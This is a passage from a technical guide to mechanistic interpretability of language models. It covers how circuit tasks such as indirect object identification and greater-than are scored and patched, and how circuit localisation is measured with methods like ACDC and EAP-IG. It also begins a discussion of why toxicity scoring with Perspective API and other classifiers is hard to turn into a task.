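For head A this is $(0-(-3))/(3-(-3)) = 0.5$. A value above 1 would mean that the patched model favours "Mary" more than the unpatched model does on the clean prompt. Head D has a negative share because its patch moves the model further from the clean answer.

Head B raises both names by the same amount. It may help the model decide that a name comes next, but the score is designed to exclude that. Heads A and C have the same share, although patching C only lowers "John" and leaves "Mary" unchanged. Head C may carry a signal against the repeated name, or the patch may have just damaged the model. The wrong answer starts out high on a corrupted prompt, so almost any damage lowers it and makes the difference look better. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

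In the TransformerLens tutorial, the real averages are 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. They differ only in sign because the tutorial uses each sentence twice, once with each person as the recipient. This balance also cancels the model's general bias towards common names. Regardless of the sentence, GPT-2 small gives "John" about one logit more than "Mary".

Other scores can be misleading. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so it can give all the credit to whichever component happens to change that answer. They trust the logit difference most for exploring, and consider accuracy a reasonable choice for confirming a circuit. Greater-than has many right answers, so it is scored by probability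 difference, which shares the first of these problems. For text where no particular token is right, researchers may use another model as the score, such as a toxicity classifier, but that model's mistakes then affect the results.

### A misleading average in the IOI study

An average can also be a bad comparison, as Wang and colleagues discovered while working on IOI. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over a reference set, and at first they used the IOI prompts themselves as that set. Removing the duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect that a name has occurred twice, then had little effect, even though the model seemed to need that information to choose a name.

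A simplified calculation shows what went wrong. Suppose that on prompt $i$ such a head writes $a_i = r + n_i$, where $r$ signals that some name is repeated and $n_i$ identifies the name. The average over $N$ IOI prompts is

$$\bar{a} = r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

The names average out in the second term, but $r$ remains unchanged because every IOI prompt repeats a name. Later heads therefore kept receiving the signal that Wang and colleagues thought they had removed.

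They solved this by averaging over sentences with three different names, where no name is repeated, so the average no longer contains $r$. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Averaging over all templates would have removed grammatical information that they wanted to keep. In general, averaging keeps only the information that is constant across the reference set.

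Even with the right reference prompts, a circuit's score depends on how the other heads' outputs are replaced. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the same 26-head circuit on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 an empty circuit. The circuit scored 0.956 when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over three-name sentences, but only 0.644 when they used outputs from individual three-name sentences.

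### Templates and token positions

Patching usually copies an activation from one position in a prompt to the same position in another. If one prompt has an extra token, the activation for a name may end up on a comma. Averaging across prompts has the same problem. The TransformerLens tutorial therefore uses single-token names and prompts of equal length, and suggests adding filler words where necessary.

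Each position in the greater-than prompts has the same role in every prompt. The IOI templates vary more, but Wang and colleagues could still mark the positions that mattered, such as the recipient's name, both mentions of the giver, and the last word. Positions in ordinary text rarely match even that closely from one example to the next. Many automatic methods avoid this difficulty by adding up a connection's importance over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can mislead in two ways.

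- **Cancellation.** A connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another adds up to 0, and the method discards it.
- **Overestimation.** A connection that scores 1 at each of five positions beats one that scores 3 at the single position where it matters.

To measure the first effect, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for IOI twice, once allowing cancellation and once preventing it. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, whereas lists made with the same method from different samples of prompts differed by 3.9%. Overestimation had an effect of about the same size.

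The paper's own method scores each connection separately at each position, including those through which attention moves information between positions. On the greater-than task, it found circuits that were about as faithful as the older method's but had far fewer connections.

To handle prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans and call the set of labels a schema. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject, even though they differ in length. They add up the scores within each span, average them over the prompts, and build a circuit whose positions are spans. To test this circuit on a sentence, they convert the spans back into tokens.

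A language model can write the schema, but it may group together tokens that the studied model processes differently. For the greater-than task, the first automatic schema put all four digits of the starting year in one span. Human researchers had separated the century from the last two digits, which the task depends on. When Haklay and colleagues told the language model which tokens most affected the studied model's output, it made the same split. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from the human schema.

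Schemas still require the same spans in the same order, so a sentence that puts the recipient before the giver may need a separate schema. They also don't make a task work on every model. Haklay and colleagues ran IOI on both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, but could not run greater-than on Llama because Llama's tokeniser doesn't fit the task.

### Testing the behaviour from outside

Before searching for a mechanism, the researcher has to know where the behaviour occurs. This requires only prompts and outputs, and a small model takes so little compute to run that every prompt can be tested. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that the original templates can produce with one of the two name orders. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 sentences.

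These failures cluster on certain names. When Lisa is the giver and Katie the recipient, the logit difference averages just 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model is close to guessing. It also does badly when Lisa gives to Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. But the average across all recipients other than Katie is 1.82, so ronakrm overstates the result by saying that GPT-2 does not do IOI for Lisa. Still, anyone who studied the mechanism on Lisa and Katie would be explaining a behaviour that GPT-2 barely shows for that pair. Two larger versions of GPT-2 failed on only 0.044% and 0.064% of the sentences, with no obvious pattern.

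The object can matter as well as the names, and a researcher who treats objects as interchangeable would miss its effect. In the 300 prompts of *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 in which someone gives away "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. In four other random samples of prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed at 75% or higher. These rates aren't comparable with ronakrm's, because this test also counted other continuations, such as "the", as failures.

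It also helps to include prompts where the supposed rule should give a different answer. On the original greater-than prompts, GPT-2 small's top answer was always valid. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the right answer is a number below 32, but on prompts of this form the model still gives larger numbers a higher probability. It also tends to continue short lists of random years with a larger number. The behaviour is therefore better described as "GPT-2 small raises the probability of numbers above the previous one, in certain kinds of sentence" than as "GPT-2 small understands how long wars last". Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit was responsible for the wrong answers about when wars started.

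### What an average score hides

The 40% standard deviation in the IOI logit difference is about 1.4, if Wang and colleagues meant a share of the average. Across the eight prompts in the TransformerLens tutorial, the logit difference averages 3.55 but ranges from 1.72 to 5.77, so the right name is about 6 times as probable as the wrong one in one prompt and about 320 times as probable in another. A researcher who reports only the average treats these as the same behaviour. An average can also combine prompts that the model handles through different mechanisms, such as the two name orders that Franco and colleagues separated.

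A logit difference between two names also ignores every other word. In the original study, GPT-2 small almost always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names. In the tutorial's first example, the most likely word other than "Mary" was "the".

Rare failures almost disappear in an average. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts, and it chose the wrong name on 884 of them. When the outputs of heads outside the original circuit were replaced with their averages, the circuit made the same choice as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Agreement over all the prompts was about 98.8%, which looks excellent, but the circuit gives the correct answer on most of the prompts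 where the model fails, so it cannot explain those failures.

One possible explanation is that the errors are close calls, where any small disturbance could change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model chose by a similar margin, and a gap remained in every IOI setup. They then added 63 combinations of attention head and position to the circuit. On new prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

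The original circuit lacked information about the object, among other things. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced and the original did not, and replaced the information the larger circuit received from the object word with information from the word "snack". In 107 of these cases, the circuit switched to the right name. The object therefore affects which name the model chooses, although the three-step rule for IOI does not include it.

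Whether this matters depends on what the circuit is for. A researcher who only wants to know how GPT-2 small gets IOI right can reasonably treat the model's errors as noise. But someone studying when a model fails should report agreement on right and wrong answers separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

### Faults in a task and how they show

| Fault | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
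| The corrupted prompt still allows the original answer | The clean and corrupted scores are close together, and the shares restored swing wildly | Change the fact that determines the answer |
| The corrupted prompt changes too much | Patching picks out components that handle grammar, topic or language | Change one fact at a time |
| The average still contains the information to be removed | Removing components that should matter has little effect | Average over prompts where that information is absent |
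| A constant answer gets a good score | The score stays high when the input changes but the output doesn't | Add a second score, such as cutoff sharpness |
| The patch damages the model | The difference improves, but the right answer's own score does not rise | Check the two answers separately |
| The prompts don't line up | Effects spread over neighbouring positions or vanish when templates are mixed | Use equal lengths or labelled spans |
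| The tokeniser splits the answer unexpectedly | The model does badly on a few answers that look no harder than the rest | Print the tokens and exclude those answers |
| The behaviour is missing for some prompts | Failures cluster on one name, object or template | Report results by group, and run every combination if possible |
| The rule is wrong | The model gives the same kind of answer where the rule requires another | Write prompts on which two possible rules disagree |
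| The average combines different cases | The scores vary widely, or a circuit works on one group of prompts and not another | Plot individual prompts and analyse the groups separately |

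## Measuring whether the behaviour is localised

Even when a task has a sound comparison and score, researchers have to measure how much of the model contributes to it. A behaviour is localised if a small share of the components produces most of it, and distributed if many components each contribute a little. Computation can also be redundant, with several components each able to perform the same function.

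### Telling the cases apart

Three hypothetical models each have 100 components and a logit difference of 4. In the first, three heads add 1.2 each and the other 97 components add 0.4 in total. In the second, every component adds 0.04. In the third, three heads add a combined 3.6 whether one, two or all three of them are working, and the other 97 again add 0.4 in total.

| Model | Components needed to keep 85% | Loss from removing the largest one | Loss from removing the largest three |
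|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 3 | 30% | 90% |
| Distributed | 85 | 1% | 3% |
| Redundant | 1 | 0% | 90% |

Removing one component at a time has almost no effect in either the distributed model or the redundant one. Removing the largest three together distinguishes the two models, but only if the researcher knows which three to remove.

In the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), backup heads can stand in for the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns, they found many components that each contribute a little. They suspect that most language model behaviours consist of many correlations and heuristics spread across the model in this way.

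### Circuit size and necessity

The simplest measure of localisation is the size of the smallest circuit that keeps a set share of the behaviour. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used it on ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They scored sufficiency as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

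Here $m$ is the full model's score on the task, $m_C$ is its score when everything outside the circuit receives corrupted activations, and $m_\varnothing$ is its score when the whole model receives them. They ranked the edges by their estimated effect and added them from the top until $F$ reached 0.85. On average, subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of a model's edges. Questions about which of several objects has which colour needed 3.00%, the most of any task.

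The choice of 0.85 affects these figures. $F$ rises quickly as the first edges go in, but approaches 1 only after many minor ones, so a target of 0.99 could give a much larger circuit. $F$ can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer. Reporting the circuit size at several targets is safer than reporting it at one.

Size says nothing about necessity, and necessity needs a control. Removing any part of a network does some damage, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the removed part had anything to do with the task. Li and Subramani therefore compare the circuit $S$ with a random set $R$, which contains equally many heads and MLP blocks, all from outside the circuit:

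$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R \text{ removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

Suppose a model gets every prompt right. If its accuracy falls to 20% without the circuit and to 80% without the random set, the necessity is 0.6. If accuracy falls to 20% in both cases, the necessity is 0, even though the fall is large.

### How ACDC finds a circuit

To measure a circuit's size, the researcher first has to find it. The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues does this in five steps:

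1. The researcher supplies a graph $G$ of the model, clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. The circuit $H$ starts as the whole graph.
2. The algorithm sorts the nodes from the output back to the input and visits them in that order.
3. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. This gives a trial circuit $H_{\text{new}}$.
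4. It measures how far the trial circuit's predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence $D$, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
5. It removes the edge permanently if

$$D(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

and otherwise puts it back. It then tries the next edge.

If the threshold is 0.02 and the circuit's current distance from the full model is 0.10, ACDC removes an edge that raises the distance to 0.11 and keeps one that raises it to 0.15. After the first removal, it compares further edges with 0.11 instead of 0.10, so small losses can add up. If a hundred edges each add 0.01, ACDC removes all of them, even though together they raise the distance by 1. A distributed behaviour can disappear from the circuit this way, which is a good reason to check the finished circuit's sufficiency as well as the individual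 steps.

Redundancy causes a different problem, because the algorithm keeps only one of two heads when either is enough. Cutting off the first head changes little, so the algorithm removes it. The second is then essential and stays. Which head ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of the edges affected their results.

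ACDC did well on the greater-than task. It kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, or about 0.2%. These included all five types of component that the earlier manual study had identified, and none that the study had left out.

On other tasks, the result depended heavily on what replaced the model's activations. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above 0 when it used zeros instead. The choice of score also mattered. ACDC recovered the IOI circuit less well with the logit difference than with the KL divergence, but on a task about Python documentation it did well with that task's own score.

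Searching for a circuit that scores highly on one metric also tends to miss components that lower the score. When ACDC optimised the logit difference on IOI, it did not recover the negative name movers, which reduce the logit of the correct name. When it used the KL divergence instead, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

### Does removing a circuit remove the ability?

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour on its own even if other parts of the model can produce it too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) addresses this with a statistical test of localisation, the independence test. If the circuit alone carries out the task, the rest of the model should contain no information about it, so how well the rest performs on a prompt should be statistically independent of how well the full model performs on that prompt.

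They added two other strict tests. The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The minimality test looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need. It adds random paths to the circuit and checks whether any original edge matters no more than these additions. Shi and colleagues applied all three to six circuits from earlier work:

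| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence (localisation) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |
| Induction, completing a repeated sequence | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Docstring, naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Of the four circuits found in trained models, only induction passed the localisation test. The induction and docstring circuits came from toy transformers, while the circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small.

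The independence test is very strict, because the rest of the model can be bad at the task and still fail if its scores rise and fall with the full model's. In IOI, a common name could cause this by raising both scores. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it only means that the test found no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real one.

They therefore added a looser test of whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model. The discovered circuits are therefore not arbitrary pieces of the network, even though most don't contain all of the model's information about the task.

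Some circuits also include unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about 50% from the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. In knockout tests on both tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with corrupted ones changed performance less than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when they used zeros instead, so they attribute the result to the comparison data used to corrupt the activations and advise against judging a circuit by knockouts alone.

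One of the IOI researchers later tested that circuit with another strict method, causal scrubbing. Researchers start with a hypothesis about how the circuit works and replace every activation that should not matter under that hypothesis with the activation from another prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model still shows the behaviour.

In the first version, the MLP blocks could still pass information along every path of the circuit, and the model kept 50% of its logit difference. The second version allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, and the model kept 22%, a logit difference of 0.83. Results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.13 in both versions. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the same heads, but they left all the MLP blocks running and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. The heads therefore matter a good deal,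 but their direct connections account for only a small part of the behaviour.

### Consistency and specificity

Someone choosing a task will also want to know whether the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and whether they contribute more to this task than to others. Li and Subramani measured both in the broadest test so far of whether narrow tasks have their own circuits.

For consistency, they first found a separate circuit $C_i$ for each prompt, made of the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every component that appears in at least a share $P$ of these. Their measure of reuse is the average fraction of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

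$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when the researcher removes task $B$'s circuit, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is only 2 points. The addition circuit is important for addition in that case, but hardly more so than the other tasks' circuits.

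Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of a set of school science questions. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they found circuits using 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others.

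Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time on every prompt would take far too long, so they estimated the effects with two faster methods. EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, multiplies the change in a component's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the sensitivity of the answer's score to that activation:

$$\hat{e}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^{\top}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial a_c}$$

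Here $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L_k$ is the log-probability of the right answer at one of $m = 5$ points between the two. A few runs are enough to score every component at once. The other method, relevance patching (RelP), uses a similar product but calculates the sensitivity differently.

The main results, with $P$ at 50%, were:

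| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Heads and blocks are still reused more than neurons under a stricter definition of reuse. With EAP-IG, heads and blocks that appeared in every prompt's circuit made up 38.5% of an average prompt's circuit, whereas neuron reuse was practically zero once a neuron had to appear in 85% of the circuits.

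The few neurons that do recur matter a lot. Neuron circuits had higher necessity than circuits of heads and blocks, although they make up a much smaller share of the model. The exception was IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which move names around in GPT-2 small, so neurons may be the wrong unit for that task.

The Boolean logic circuits may have had low necessity because the models had little Boolean logic ability to localise. Four of the five models answered only 57% to 72% of the problems correctly, and guessing between true and false would be right about half the time.

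The overlap between circuits explains much of the low specificity. With EAP-IG, the circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for pairs of tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 0 means no shared components and 1 means identical circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which suggests a general-purpose role.

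Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani removed only the heads and blocks that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison task's circuit. This eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, removing the components exclusive to a task's circuit reduced accuracy on different tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The low specificity doesn't seem to come from setting activations to zero, since replacing them with averages gave nearly the same pattern. The choice between EAP-IG and RelP matters much more. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Researchers should therefore check that a second method also finds a head before reporting that it belongs to a circuit.

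### Do narrow tasks have their own circuits?

A small part of the model may still be enough for a narrow task, but these results weaken the idea that this part is specific to the task. An MLP block may be in the addition circuit because it adds numbers, or because it does something every prompt needs, such as turning tokens into a usable form. Showing that the model needs the block for addition isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

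This result is compatible with the finding by Rai and colleagues that an addition circuit fails on prompts about objects in boxes, because the two studies tested different things. Rai and colleagues kept only one task's circuit, whereas Li and Subramani removed one task's circuit and tested the rest of the model. If two tasks share most of their components, removing either circuit hurts both tasks. But each task may still need a few components that the other's circuit lacks, so neither circuit can perform the other task alone.

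Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle also found much less overlap between tasks, with a median of 0.11 on the same 0-to-1 scale. They compared edges instead of nodes, and two circuits can run through the same MLP block along different connections. They also chose each circuit's size by its sufficiency, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but edges probably capture some of what distinguishes one task from another.

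On this evidence, "the IOI circuit" is best understood as the set of parts a model uses for IOI, many of which it also uses for other tasks. Li and Subramani point out that this sharing need not be a defect, because a model may build general operations and reuse them, which also gives reason to hope that findings transfer between tasks. Their evidence covers only short answers from fairly small models.

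### Localisation depends on the unit

Neither whole blocks nor single neurons are both consistent and specific. A feature from a sparse autoencoder could be a better unit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations using many units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable concept.

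Li and Subramani tested such features in Gemma-2-2B and found that the feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from autoencoder features. A researcher can therefore reasonably try neurons first, since they don't require training an autoencoder.

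In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) define new units from the model's weights. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Across tasks in models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B, circuits of these units needed fewer units and connections than the alternatives they tested to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. Most of these tests replaced a single matrix, so they show that the choice of unit can shrink one part of a circuit, but they are weaker evidence about the size of a whole circuit.

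### Localisation depends on training

Training also affects how localised a behaviour is. In their sparsest models, Gao and colleagues set all but about one in a thousand weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few input and output connections. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted text equally well, and looked for the smallest circuit in each that reached a given loss on each of 20 tasks. On average, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

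Researchers can also use circuits to predict a model's mistakes. In one task, the model had to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. Its circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues expected the model to miss the second bracket on long nested lists. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

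This localisation shows that two models can perform a task about equally well even though one uses far fewer parts to do it, so localisation depends on the model as well as the task. It doesn't show that dense models contain equally small circuits. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks in English. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for two of them, matching pronouns to names and a simplified version of IOI. For the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

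Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar result. There is no reason to expect a model to contain a circuit for the nonsense rule, but the search assembled one by choosing which parts of the model to switch off.

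The simplified IOI task produced more misleading circuits. Drori ran the search on sentences with one male and one female name, then tested the circuits on sentences where both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on these test sentences, but many of the circuits gave it nearly 0. They seem to have learned to pick the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Some runs produced a circuit that generalised and others did not, even though the runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

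These results are evidence against the search method, but not necessarily against sparse training. They also show that a small, sufficient and readable circuit can still be a wrong explanation. One easy control is a nonsense version of the task. Another control is a set of new prompts on which two possible rules give different answers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from a single weight instead of a chosen task. They set the weight to zero, find the places in ordinary text where this changes the model's predictions most, and ask a language model to write a short Python function that picks out those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the function picked out the words "import" and "from".

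To test a function, they restore the weight only where the function is true, and then only where it is false. A good function recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It also has to work on text that the language model has not seen. By their strictest count, these shares of the nonzero weights passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
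|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two Drori models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, and even in the sparse models most nonzero weights had no reliable description. Still, the results support Gao and colleagues' claim that sparse training makes individual parts easier to interpret, without relying on the search method that Drori criticised.

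### Does a location tell anyone where to intervene?

People often want to localise a behaviour so that they can change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that the place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Earlier work had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, which motivated methods that edit those weights.

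Hase and colleagues found that they could overwrite a fact by editing weights in layers other than the ones causal tracing pointed to. The tracing results did not help predict which MLP layer was best to edit. They also tried variants of the problem, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one variant, the tracing results were related to editing success, but knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better.

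This makes sense if storing a fact and overriding it are different operations. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a new signal from one layer can outweigh an existing one from another. Causal tracing may correctly locate where the model normally gets its answer but still be a poor guide to where an edit works best.

If an edit can succeed away from the place where tracing finds the fact, a successful edit is only weak evidence that the model computes the behaviour at the edited place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this inference from editing to location. The same problem applies to claims that a model stores toxicity in whichever neurons or directions reduce it when changed.

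Low specificity also makes editing harder. If an MLP block serves six tasks, editing it for one may change the other five. Li and Subramani raise this concern about methods that rewrite whole weight matrices, and consider it less pressing for methods that adjust a direction in activation space. A circuit can suggest places to try, but with either kind of method, anyone changing a behaviour still has to test the change on the target task and on others.

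### Continue, change the unit or drop the task

These measurements suggest a rule for deciding what to do with a candidate task. Its numbers are a judgement based on the circuits described above.

1. **Measure.** Start with edges between whole heads and MLP blocks. On prompts that the search did not use, find the smallest circuit that keeps 85% of the behaviour. Compare its removal with the removal of a random set of equal size, and run the same search on a nonsense version of the task.
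2. **Continue** if the circuit contains no more than a few per cent of the edges, does clearly more damage than the random set, and is much smaller than any circuit for the nonsense task. It should also hurt this task more than two or three unrelated ones. If it doesn't, the circuit can still show how the model does the task, but not what sets the task apart.
3. **Change the unit** if the circuit passes some of these checks and not others. When the same parts recur but serve every task, try smaller units, such as neurons or separate token positions. When the parts are specific but differ from prompt to prompt, sort the prompts into groups that the model may treat differently, or look for something that the changing neurons have in common, such as the signal they write.
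4. **Drop the task** if, after two or three choices of unit, removing the circuit still does no more damage than removing a random set, or the circuit keeps growing steadily as the sufficiency target rises. Before blaming the mechanism, check again that the model can do the task. With Boolean logic, four of Li and Subramani's five models barely could.

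## Why "avoid toxic text" is not yet a task

These measurements require a task with prompts, a comparison and a score. All three are easy to define for greater-than. Turning "avoid toxic text" into a task raises five problems that must each be solved separately.

### Scoring toxicity

Most research on toxic text has relied on Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that the people who labelled its training data used a looser rule, under which either rudeness or driving people away was enough.

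Researchers also disagree about what the toxicity score means. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, interprets 0.7 as seven out of ten human moderators calling the text toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the score measures neither how much people agree that a text is toxic nor how severe the toxicity is. Jigsaw normalised the score on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a mix unlike that of ordinary text.

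Perspective gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit content. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) combines these six scores into one by taking either their average or their maximum. A text that scores 0.9 for threats and 0.06 for each of the others gets 0.2 if the scores are averaged and 0.9 if the maximum is used.

RealToxicityPrompts, an influential benchmark, gives a model the openings of sentences from web pages and scores what the model writes next with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. The benchmark also used Perspective to label the original sentences as toxic or non-toxic. Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without version numbers. In a study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring the prompts with a later version changed about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which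 cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), a remark that something isn't live TV, with one swear word in it, scored 0.9956, and a passage in which a woman shouts abuse at someone scored 0.9978. Newer safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition from a written policy in the prompt, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic.

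### 1. People and classifiers draw the line in different places

HateXplain is a dataset of about 20,000 online posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the labellers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive and 35.5% of those labelled normal.

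The largest recent comparison, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), covers 1.25 million comments from news sites. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and most comments had four raters. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Labeller | Comments flagged | Kappa with the crowd |
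|---|---|---|
| Majority of the crowd | 7.6% | |
| One rater, against the majority of the others | 10.0% | 0.43 |
| Detoxify | 3.8% | 0.44 |
| CardiffNLP's classifier for offensive language | 15.5% | 0.45 |
| Dynabench's classifier for hate speech | 6.6% | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | 0.10 |

Some of this spread comes from the choice of threshold, and some classifiers are designed to detect hate or offence rather than toxicity. But when Yue and Vance made each classifier flag as many comments as the crowd did, kappa still ranged from 0.11 to 0.71. The classifiers at the top of that range had been trained partly on the same crowd's labels.

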